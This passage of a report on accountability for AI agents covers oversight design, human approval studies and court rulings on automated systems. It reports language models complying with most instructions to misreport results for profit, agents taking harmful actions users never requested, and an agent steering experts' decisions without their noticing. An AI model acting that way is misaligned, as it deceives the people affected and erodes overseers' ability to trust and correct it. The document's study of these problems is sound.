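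The group is running simulations on a supercomputer to compare AULA with existing controls, and will publish the results separately. The paper says they will provide "quantitative validation of this paper's theses", which assumes a favourable result. The result will depend heavily on which existing controls the researchers choose and how well they configure them. For example, a $600 card with short-lived permissions would be a stronger baseline than an agent with only written instructions.

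The writers also have a financial interest in the result. Most of them work for Nooriam, a company that has filed provisional patent applications covering the architecture. Three also work for LexChip, which has filed another application, and the same three founded a third firm, Stirling & Rose. All three firms are partners in the project to test AULA, according to the University of Western Australia's *Project launch* (2026). The partners also include several universities and a supercomputing centre.

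The patents and jobs don't make the design wrong, and the paper discloses them. But the paper argues that agents can't be used responsibly without infrastructure of this kind, and that organisations should admit only registered agents. If governments agreed, they could create a large market for these firms. The two communication protocols are meant to be open to anyone, but the paper expressly offers no licence under the patents. A government considering AULA should want it tested by people who don't stand to profit from it.

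### Reasonableness as code

Legal standards such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are hard to translate into code because their meaning depends on circumstances that nobody can list in advance. Blycha and colleagues argue that the code doesn't have to translate them. They pair the standard with a precise rule, which may require something quite different. In their example, an agent must act "as a good agent" when it buys cinema tickets. The paired rule requires it to ask for instructions five times every 24 hours, and to buy nothing if no one answers.

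The software enforces the rule, and a court can still apply the standard afterwards. If the parties dispute their rights, the ordinary language prevails by default. The parties can also have a person or an AI model judge each act against the standard beforehand and send doubtful cases to someone responsible.

This is a good answer to the claim that such contracts are impossible to write, but it doesn't make the agent reasonable. An agent that makes all five calls and follows the instructions passes the check, even if a sensible buyer would have noticed that the film had already started. The protection depends on how closely the precise rule approximates the standard, and Blycha and colleagues admit that poor drafting can do more harm than good. If a language model makes the judgement instead, the check can fail in the same ways as the agent.

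Many useful limits don't need such judgement. A program can compare a price with a ceiling or a date with an expiry date. It could also have checked whether the seller of the lamp was the same seller who was about to pay for it. Software should enforce these rules and leave people to judge whether the carpenter got a fair price.

### Who writes the rules

A clause that blocks an act takes effect immediately, while anyone who thinks it unfair has to dispute it later. This gives power to whoever writes the clause. For example, a large timber supplier could offer thousands of small workshops a standard contract with machine-readable terms that let the supplier keep deposits automatically. A carpenter would probably accept the terms or buy elsewhere, even if she could in theory negotiate, and she would have to complain if the software wrongly kept her $50.

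Blycha and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They argue that companies that build AI agents shouldn't own or run the legal infrastructure that governs them, because nobody should judge their own case. They want an independent register, and duties of impartiality for anyone whose system decides questions between two parties. They haven't settled whether the registrar must also be independent of the companies that run those systems.

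Even if the people who run the system are independent, individual contracts can still have unfair terms. In AULA, a drafting tool would suggest clauses from a curated library for the parties or their lawyers to approve, so its curators would shape many contracts at once. Courts can strike out unfair terms under consumer law, but usually after the terms have taken effect. Automatic penalties therefore need a quick and cheap appeal process, ideally one that returns the money while the dispute is open.

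### Agents and people outside the system

AULA can't stop an unregistered agent from running. Its members can only refuse to deal with one. Blycha and colleagues accept that someone with enough means and motive can operate outside AULA, and they expect it to reduce harm more as a larger share of participants register. The first businesses to join would therefore bear the costs while most agents were still unregistered.

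Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts because the banks can't tell what the customer authorised. This protects customers from some fraud, but it also shuts out honest agents. A register could let them back in, provided that a one-person workshop can afford to join.

People who never signed a contract are harder to include. The marketplace and the payment company could have prevented the $900 payment by agreeing to take refunds only from the seller of the returned item. The carpenter had no part in their agreement and couldn't have asked for that clause. Blycha and colleagues leave harm to such outsiders to the courts, and say the most significant legal question their design leaves open is how private contracts interact with the general law of liability.

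## Human approval and named owners

After the $900 mistake, the marketplace's managers might propose the two most common ways to put a person in charge of an agent. A clerk would have to approve each refund before the money moves, and the head of seller payments would become the agent's named owner, the employee who answers for it inside the company. The owner would set the agent's permissions and deal with the consequences when it fails.

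A person can notice what an automatic limit misses, such as a refund ten times the price of the lamp. But the clerk needs time to read the request before the payment goes out. Anandarajan observes that in many organisations people get involved only after an agent has acted, when a price looks wrong or a customer complains. The clerk also needs to see the shopper's message about a lamp next to the order for a dining table, because an order number and a matching surname alone give her no reason to object. She has to know the business well enough to recognise a strange refund. And she needs the power to refuse it, and to stop the agent if the mistakes continue, without getting into trouble for slowing things down.

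The owner needs the same things over a longer period, including time set aside for the agent, access to its logs, some understanding of how it works, and permission to switch it off at any time without asking another department. Companies often can't provide this. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners who govern AI in large companies. Some of these companies have thousands of agents, many built by employees with no technical training. The practitioners said it was difficult for people to oversee every agent and its decisions, and they feared that agents would keep giving themselves tasks with no clear owner to stop them.

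### What one reviewer can check

At two minutes a decision, the clerk can clear 240 refunds in an eight-hour day, if she takes no breaks. Suppose the marketplace runs 20 agents and each proposes six refunds an hour around the clock. That makes 2,880 refunds a day, enough work for twelve clerks. If the marketplace employs only one, she has ten seconds per refund.

Two minutes is a guess, since it takes a few seconds to see that a lamp isn't a table and much longer to decide whether a photo shows a crack. The marketplace can double the number of agents in an afternoon, and it would then need another twelve clerks. At some point the clerks cost more than the agents save, and a manager will be tempted to let them go through the queue faster.

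Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has this problem with its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports from the same study that interactive sessions were idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer. One engineer compared the work to babysitting a child who sounds as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. Few companies use agents this heavily, so these figures suggest where others may be heading more than where they are now.

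### How people approve in practice

The most detailed measurements come from a study Anthropic published in February 2026 on how people supervise Claude Code, its agent for programmers. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

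The researchers took this as a sign that people learn to supervise more efficiently. Blockchain News reports that they argued against requiring human approval of every action because it would add friction without making anyone safer. The Decoder was less impressed, noting that experienced users give the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have changed a setting they never liked. People who had a bad experience may also have stopped using the product, leaving more trusting users in the experienced group. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether people interrupted the right actions.

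Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), which describes the resulting "approval fatigue" as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. To find out whether people are reading the prompts, someone has to include a request they should refuse.

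Anthropic tested whether human approval stops dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company's automated classifier, which looks for destructive or irreversible actions, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier had let through, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the total blocked to 943.

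Anthropic has a commercial reason to like this result, because an agent that asks fewer questions is more useful to customers. The testers worked in a test environment, where deleting a file would have done them no harm, so programmers may be more careful with their own code. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison supports the result, but it is weaker evidence because a model graded the harm and users weren't randomly assigned to either mode. Despite these limits, the real figure could be several times higher than 13.6% and most dangerous commands would still be approved.

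People are more demanding when the question is broader. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Many probably rejected a plan because it didn't suit them, not because it was dangerous, but they must have read it to know that. It therefore seems better to ask the clerk a few questions about how the agent should handle refunds than to ask her to approve every payment.

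Anthropic made the automated check the default on its individual and team plans in August. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why expertise doesn't solve the problem

Even a well-educated reviewer with plenty of time can end up agreeing with the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, tested this assumption on 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of policies and treatments. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es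 zu merken* (2026), each specialist spent about an hour working with an agent to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice programme.

The analysis involved four choices of method, each between two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants, who didn't know about the coin flips, chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

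Both options were reasonable, so none of these people made a mistake by agreeing. They had no colleague to consult, and their decisions affected no real farmers. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. But the effect is very large, and it matters for accountability because a signature is supposed to show that a person made the decision. The experts' own accounts mostly left out the agent that had steered them, so an investigator relying on those accounts would have missed its influence.

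The Transmitter recounts older research that found similar effects with other tools. In a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms, the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated detection tool. Estate agents with years of experience let a manipulated listing price influence their valuations as much as students did, but unlike the students, they largely denied it.

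### The moral crumple zone

Suppose the marketplace's only clerk, who spends ten seconds on each refund, approves the $900 one. The log records her name, the time and the word "approved", so the marketplace can truthfully say that an employee checked the payment. Her manager may give her a warning, but nobody asks who decided that one person should check 2,880 refunds a day.

When an automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in 2019, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human approval step can therefore make accountability worse, because it gives people someone to blame before anyone has examined the system.

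A 2026 interview study gives some idea of what this is like for workers. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 US-based workers. Six worked in healthcare, and the other ten were split evenly between finance and management. Each had spent at least three months regularly using an AI system at work that supports or makes decisions. The interviews took place at their workplaces and lasted about 90 minutes.

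The researchers found that the AI played one of three roles. As an assistant, it advised a professional, such as a doctor, who made the decision and remained responsible for it. As a manager, it produced a schedule or an allocation that became the default, and workers had to justify departing from it. As an arbiter, it made the decision itself, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. One finance worker said the system decides but "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer."

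The gap between responsibility and authority was widest for workers with an arbiter. They needed reasons they could give customers, including what a customer could change to get a different answer. They also wanted a way to report circumstances the system couldn't detect, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency. Without these, they had to defend decisions they couldn't change or fully explain.

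Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is. The researchers chose contrasting cases and didn't speak to the managers who bought the systems or the customers who received the decisions. The systems may not have been agents in the sense used here. But SmarterArticles cites a longer field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, by Anne-Sophie Mayer and two colleagues, which also found that employers expect workers to defend AI decisions they didn't make. The marketplace's help desk could easily be in the same position if it has to explain to the carpenter why the agent took her money.

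### What the expert panel recommended

Boston Consulting Group reports that 69% of executives in its survey with MIT Sloan Management Review agreed that holding AI agents accountable requires new management approaches. There is less agreement on what those approaches should be.

In September 2026 the same two organisations asked a panel of AI experts whether responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 who responded agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company Instalily.ai, called the autonomous decision maker "a governance fiction" that lets companies evade blame. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that such governance doesn't necessarily fail. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global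 Management would avoid treating agents this way for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine for others.

The vote records the opinions of 29 invited experts, and no one has tested whether the majority is right. The vote also doesn't settle what should replace the fiction. The article on the panel recommends naming a human who is accountable for every decision. It also recommends governing the whole system, including the developers who built it and the company that deploys it, so that responsibility is shared.

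SmarterArticles argues that naming an owner and sharing responsibility across several companies are recommendations in tension, because a company can write down a name in a minute, while sharing responsibility takes contracts and negotiation. Companies may therefore only name an owner. The two are compatible, though, if the named owner is the person who must respond and the rest of the system determines who has to change something or pay. For the refund, the head of seller payments could have to answer the carpenter's letter, and the search company could still have to repair its matching.

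### Dishonesty by delegation

People in the crumple zone get blamed for things they didn't control. An owner who has control can also misuse an agent by giving it a goal and not asking how the agent reaches it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) studied this in 13 experiments.

Most of the studies used a die-rolling game. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting all sixes paid 60 cents. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it, and the researchers varied how participants instructed the program.

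| Who reported the rolls | What the researchers counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reporting every roll correctly | 95% |
| A program that followed the participant's rules | A rule to report each number as it fell | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Choosing the accurate set out of three | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Setting a seven-step dial to "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

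A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, found almost the same rates among those who delegated. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people feel less dishonest when they give a vague instruction. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to admit to himself that he is cheating, but he can turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to the program.

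The 15% is close to the one in seven, or about 14%, who would have counted as honest if everyone had set the dial at random. Choosing at random among the three training sets would have counted as honest a third of the time. Some participants may also have turned the dial to the middle without thinking of it as cheating. The main findings held when the researchers measured the reported rolls instead, so the effect is probably real, but these percentages shouldn't be read as the share of people willing to lie.

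The later experiments used ordinary written instructions and compared human agents with language models. People asked machines to cheat no more than they asked other people to, except in a task about declaring income for tax, where they did so slightly more. The agents' compliance differed more. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while the models followed about 95% in the die-rolling game and about 60% in the tax task. A general reminder about fairness had little effect on most models. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's own instructions, worked best, but a company would have to write one separately for each task.

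The stakes were tiny, the participants were Americans recruited online, and nobody worked in a team. The four models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are out of date, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the results for the dial don't depend on the model, because they concern what people ask for.

If the head of seller payments tells the agent to "keep the cost of refunds down", the agent might start charging refunds to sellers, which she never asked for. A human employee might have objected. A clerk who approves refunds one by one may not notice the pattern. An owner should therefore answer for the goals she sets as well as the actions she approves, and the company should keep her instructions with the agent's other records.

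### Why name an owner anyway

Gallagher (2026), in *AI Agents Are Making Decisions for Your Business. Who’s Accountable?*, defends named ownership because, without it, the answer to who is accountable when something goes wrong becomes "nobody specifically". Naming an owner should also help before anything goes wrong. If the head of seller payments knows beforehand that she'll have to explain a bad refund, she has a reason to find out how to stop the agent, test that this works, and ask why it may pay up to $1,000. When ten managers share the agent, each can assume that another has done this work. Under Singapore's guidance on agents, organisations should likewise keep people accountable for them.

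Naming an owner for each agent also helps people outside the company. The carpenter's complaint has to reach someone who can order a refund and correct the fault, though she doesn't need to know the owner's name. Almost all the practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted to start with an inventory that lists every agent, its owner, where it runs and whether it is active. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance products, so they have a commercial interest in this finding, but a company would struggle to switch off an agent it doesn't know it has.

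This defence is convincing if owners have the means to do the job. If the head of seller payments owns 40 agents and has four hours a week for them, each gets six minutes. She can't prepare for much in that time, and naming her as the owner would mainly give the marketplace someone to blame. Agents also need new owners when their current ones change jobs, because the agents keep running.

### Fewer decisions and more authority

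The most obvious fix is to send people only the unusual cases. Huk's *From Capabilities to Responsibilities* calls the ordinary approval queue a "Scalability Trap", in which reviewers stop reading because the backlog keeps growing. Under Huk's proposal, people write the rules, software enforces them, and a person sees only the cases the rules don't settle. In one example, an AI insurance agent may quote for properties worth up to £10 million. A £15 million property goes to a senior underwriter, who no longer has to look at every £2 million one.

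In Huk's design, a case also goes to a person when the agent reports low confidence or takes too long to produce a decision. The reviewer sees the same information the agent had and can approve, change or reject the proposal. Software then checks that circumstances haven't changed before carrying out the proposal. If the same kind of exception keeps coming up, somebody should rewrite the rule.

In the marketplace, a rule could send the clerk every refund above $500 and every refund larger than the price of the item in the complaint. The $900 refund would have met both conditions. If 5% of the 2,880 daily refunds met at least one, she would have 144 to check, with a little over three minutes for each.

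Huk presents a design but not a test of it, and acknowledges that badly chosen thresholds either send reviewers too many cases or hide cases they should see. His example limit of three escalations per agent per hour would allow 1,440 a day from 20 agents, which is work for six clerks. He also accepts that language models estimate their own uncertainty poorly, so if an agent were confident but wrong about a $90 refund, the case would never reach the clerk.

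Sampling can find some of those mistakes. Suppose the clerk also checks 144 randomly chosen refunds each day, and a fault makes 2% of refunds wrong. If she recognises every wrong refund she sees, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one on the first day. If she is only as attentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, the chance falls to about a third. The marketplace could measure her attention by planting a few fake refunds in the queue, as long as it uses the result to adjust her workload and not to punish her.

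Random checks can reveal that the agent has a problem, but they do little for any one victim, because a 5% sample misses 95% of the wrong payments. They work best for small refunds that the marketplace can reverse. Payments that it can't reverse still need a person's review or a reliable automated check before they go out.

The remaining fix is to match authority to responsibility. In *Claude Fable doesn’t buy the jobless apocalypse*, O'Reilly quotes a passage generated by Anthropic's model, which says that in a good arrangement the person who bears the risk has the time, pay, training and power to question the system and refuse its output. The list is sensible, though an AI model's text isn't evidence that the arrangement works. Most advice on human oversight leaves out pay, which matters because a clerk who can be blamed for a $900 loss has a more demanding job than one who only clicks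 a button.

The marketplace would let the clerk pause the agent on her own authority and protect her if the pause turned out to be unnecessary. It would also record how long she had for each decision and what her screen showed. An investigator handling a dispute would then see, along with her name, that she had ten seconds to decide and no picture of the lamp, and would next question whoever designed the queue.

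## How existing law assigns an agent's acts

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't be a defendant and a court can't order it to do anything. A court can order the marketplace to repay the carpenter, and it can question the manager who assigned one clerk 2,880 refunds a day. Courts have to identify a person or company behind the agent, and how they do so differs between contract law, negligence and product liability.

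The carpenter's own agent is a good test because this time she may have to pay. Suppose she asks it to buy $400 of oak from a timber yard that lets regular customers order on account. It orders $4,000 of walnut instead, and the yard cuts the boards to size. The yard's website is slow to confirm the order, so the agent resends it thousands of times in an hour, until the yard's stock system crashes and loses a week of records. The yard wants $4,000 for the walnut and $6,000 for repairs and lost sales.

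### Who pays for the wrong boards

The yard would sue the carpenter for breach of contract to recover the $4,000. It would have to prove that they agreed on these boards at this price, that it kept its side of the deal and that she hasn't paid. It wouldn't have to show that anyone was careless or explain why the agent chose walnut. It also doesn't matter that nobody in the workshop saw the order, because almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

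The carpenter would reply that she never authorised walnut. Agency law decides when someone who acts for another person commits that person to a deal. If she had sent an apprentice, she would have to pay for anything she had told him to buy and anything she had led the yard to believe he was allowed to buy. Only a person can be an agent in this legal sense, so an AI agent doesn't qualify. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way the user didn't expect.

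In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company has to honour a contract that an employee signs in its name, and he sees no reason to exempt it when software signs instead. The comparison could help the carpenter, because an employee, unlike a tool, can exceed his authority. But she would probably lose on either view if she had ordered through the agent for six months and paid every bill, because the yard would have had good reason to think that the agent could buy walnut. If she won, the yard would be worse off than if an apprentice had placed the order, because it could sue an apprentice for claiming authority he didn't have but couldn't sue the software.

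She could also argue that the yard must have noticed the mistake, since the order was ten times the usual size. Courts in many countries won't let a seller profit from an error it knew about. But if the yard's software accepted the order, nobody at the yard knew of the mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. The court asked what the programmer on the winning side had known when he wrote his program, and ruled that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades. That approach suited a program that always responds to the same input in the same way. It is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because no one specified in advance which orders it would place or accept.

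If the carpenter has to pay, she may try to recover the money from the developer, but the developer's terms of service probably rule this out. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm* (2026) reports that, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, courts may look closely at such terms when the company that wrote them designed or controlled the agent.

### Who pays for the crashed system

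The order contract doesn't cover crashing the yard's computers, so the yard would probably have to sue for negligence to recover the $6,000. It would need to prove that the defendant owed it a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and thereby caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. It could sue the carpenter over how she set up the agent, or the developer over how it built the agent. The claim against the developer looks stronger because a limit on repeated requests takes almost no work to add, and programmers have known for decades that too many requests can crash a server, which few carpenters know.

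The developer might say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an AI bill, warns that courts may struggle to apply tests of foreseeability and blame to systems that behave unpredictably. The main reply to the responsibility gap also applies in law, where Blycha and colleagues argue that the defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), which they cite, post office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy was severely burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The boy won because burns were an obvious danger, even though no one could have expected the explosion. Blycha and colleagues add that enough incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have now been published that a deployer ought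 to know the risk.

This seems right, and it makes foreseeability a smaller obstacle than it first appears. But a developer may foresee that its agent will occasionally misbehave and take every reasonable precaution, and the agent may still crash the yard's system. Under negligence law, the yard then bears the loss because the developer wasn't careless. Reasonable precautions are also hard to define in such a young industry. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct that passes for reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry standards are established.

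The yard's claim may also fail because American and English courts often refuse to compensate financial losses in negligence when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. The yard would therefore want to argue that its lost records were property. The carpenter would have the same difficulty recovering her original $900 if she sued the search company for picking the wrong order. Her contract with the marketplace is more useful because it may let her claim the money without proving that anyone was careless.

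The yard could instead sue the developer, arguing that the agent is a defective product. It would have to prove that the agent had a defect, such as a design that allows unlimited requests, and that this defect caused the crash. Product liability is in principle about the condition of the product rather than the conduct of its maker, but American design claims often depend on whether a safer design was reasonably available, which is close to asking whether the developer took care. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. The developer can argue, too, that the agent changed after the sale, when the carpenter connected new tools and its memory filled up with her orders.

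### Rulings on what a system said

Courts have so far found it easiest to assign responsibility for what an agent says. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* recounts that the reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule. The airline refused the discount, and in February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees.

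The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though the correct rule was elsewhere on the same website. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave false information through the chatbot, and that Moffatt relied on that information and lost money as a result.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The case is famous for this paraphrase, which many later accounts present as the airline's own claim. The decision carries little weight as a precedent. The law professor Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called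 it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem, though he expected many similar cases.

A German court has since examined the question in much more depth. In January 2026, when people typed a publishing house's name into Google, it suggested adding the word for "scam". Google's AI summary then answered that there were signs of fraud and falsely linked the publisher to dubious companies. The publisher and a related company complained by email in February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, and three weeks later it asked for more information. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

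German law normally protects search engines from liability for content on other people's websites until someone points out an obvious violation. The court held that this protection didn't apply because the summaries were Google's own statements. They had new wording and their own structure, and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared each summary with its sources. Google argued that users know they should check AI output. The court replied that users' ability to check a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it, and that the summaries would be of little use if readers had to verify every one.

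The court also reasoned that if Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have had no effective protection against claims that were false but not obviously so. They couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made those claims. This reasoning applies well beyond search engines.

The judgment is a limited guide to agents. It is an interim order, and Google said in June that it intended to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026). It also awards no damages. Under German law, a court can order someone to stop a continuing violation without finding them at fault, but a claim for compensation usually requires fault.

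Words are also easier to prove than actions. The publishers showed the court copies of the summaries, and it was clear that Google had displayed them. The timber yard would have to prove which software sent the requests, on whose behalf, and whether the requests caused the crash.

### Rulings on what a system did

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility for an automated system's acts, although the case concerns screening software and not an agent that plans its own steps. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through a hiring platform run by the software company Workday and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

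American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be such an agent if employers had given it the job of rejecting applicants. The agent in this ruling is the company, since software can't be a defendant, although some summaries, including PYMNTS's, say it was the AI tool. The court saw no reason to treat delegating this work to software differently from delegating it to a person.

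At the hearing, the judge had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the design. If the vendor weren't liable either, apparently nobody would be. The court therefore interpreted the statute to close this gap, much as the Munich judges did two years later.

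In its 2024 order, the court assumed that Mobley's allegations were true and decided only that the case could continue. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In 2026 the court let them argue that the software disadvantaged older applicants even if nobody intended this, and in July it refused to let Workday appeal that decision early.

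The dispute is now largely about evidence. In two filings on 10 November, Workday opposed the wider class action and asked the court to break up the age group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000 applicants. Customers choose whether to turn these features on, and by Workday's count 112 of the employers had done so while nearly 500 had not. Workday also says that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from employers that had turned the features on and from those that had not. The court will hear Workday's arguments on 9 March 2027, about four years after Mobley sued.

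The applicants can't easily find out more. Workday says the data it has given them doesn't include people's ages. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in June the court also let Workday withhold the results of its bias tests, because attorney-client privilege protects them. A claimant with a good legal theory may therefore be unable to show that the software affected her.

The first ruling by a US federal appeals court on an AI agent came on 4 August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can browse and buy things in a user's Amazon account when the user asks. Amazon complained that the assistant broke Amazon's terms of service and didn't identify itself as an AI agent, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March a district court sided with Amazon and temporarily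 barred the assistant from the store, reasoning that the user's permission wasn't enough, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. On the facts before it, the court concluded that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" Amazon's site, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The court wrote that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on the user's direction and on those instructions (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). Perplexity was therefore unlikely to have broken the hacking laws, and the court sent the case back to the lower court.

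This ruling helps people who want an agent to shop for them, but it is a problem for the timber yard. By the same reasoning, the carpenter, not the developer, accessed the yard's ordering system, and she didn't intend to damage anything. The hacking law requires proof of intent, so a claim against either of them under that law would probably fail. The ruling doesn't stop the yard from suing the developer for negligence, since a company can be careless without accessing anyone's computer. A court might also treat the carpenter's agent differently because it did something she never asked for, whereas the assistant in the Ninth Circuit case was following directions.

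### California's ban on one defence

California has ruled out one defense the developer might raise against the yard. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 and added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

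The law creates no new ground for suing and doesn't reverse the burden of proof. Under negligence law, the yard must still prove duty, carelessness, causation and loss. The defendant can still raise every other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can show that someone else was partly at fault. The developer couldn't argue that the agent decided by itself to flood the website, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have expected this, that the yard's server was badly configured, or that the carpenter had connected a faulty tool.

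The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow. It may also be hard to apply, because much of the evidence for a forbidden argument about autonomy can also support a permitted one about foreseeability. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts might exclude all evidence of what an AI system did. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available.

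The need for the law is debatable. The California Senate's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final vote, says there were no examples of the defence succeeding. The only attempt it cites, by Air Canada, failed. The law therefore probably changes few outcomes. It may still save victims some time and money, because they no longer have to argue against the defence in each case. It covers users as well as companies, so the carpenter couldn't blame her agent's autonomy either.

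### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will soon remove some of the difficulties with product liability. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, so the developer of a commercial AI agent can be liable as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

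An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Blycha and colleagues point to Article 7(2), under which a court considers the product's reasonably foreseeable use and whether it can keep learning after it reaches the market. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the product reached the market if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control.

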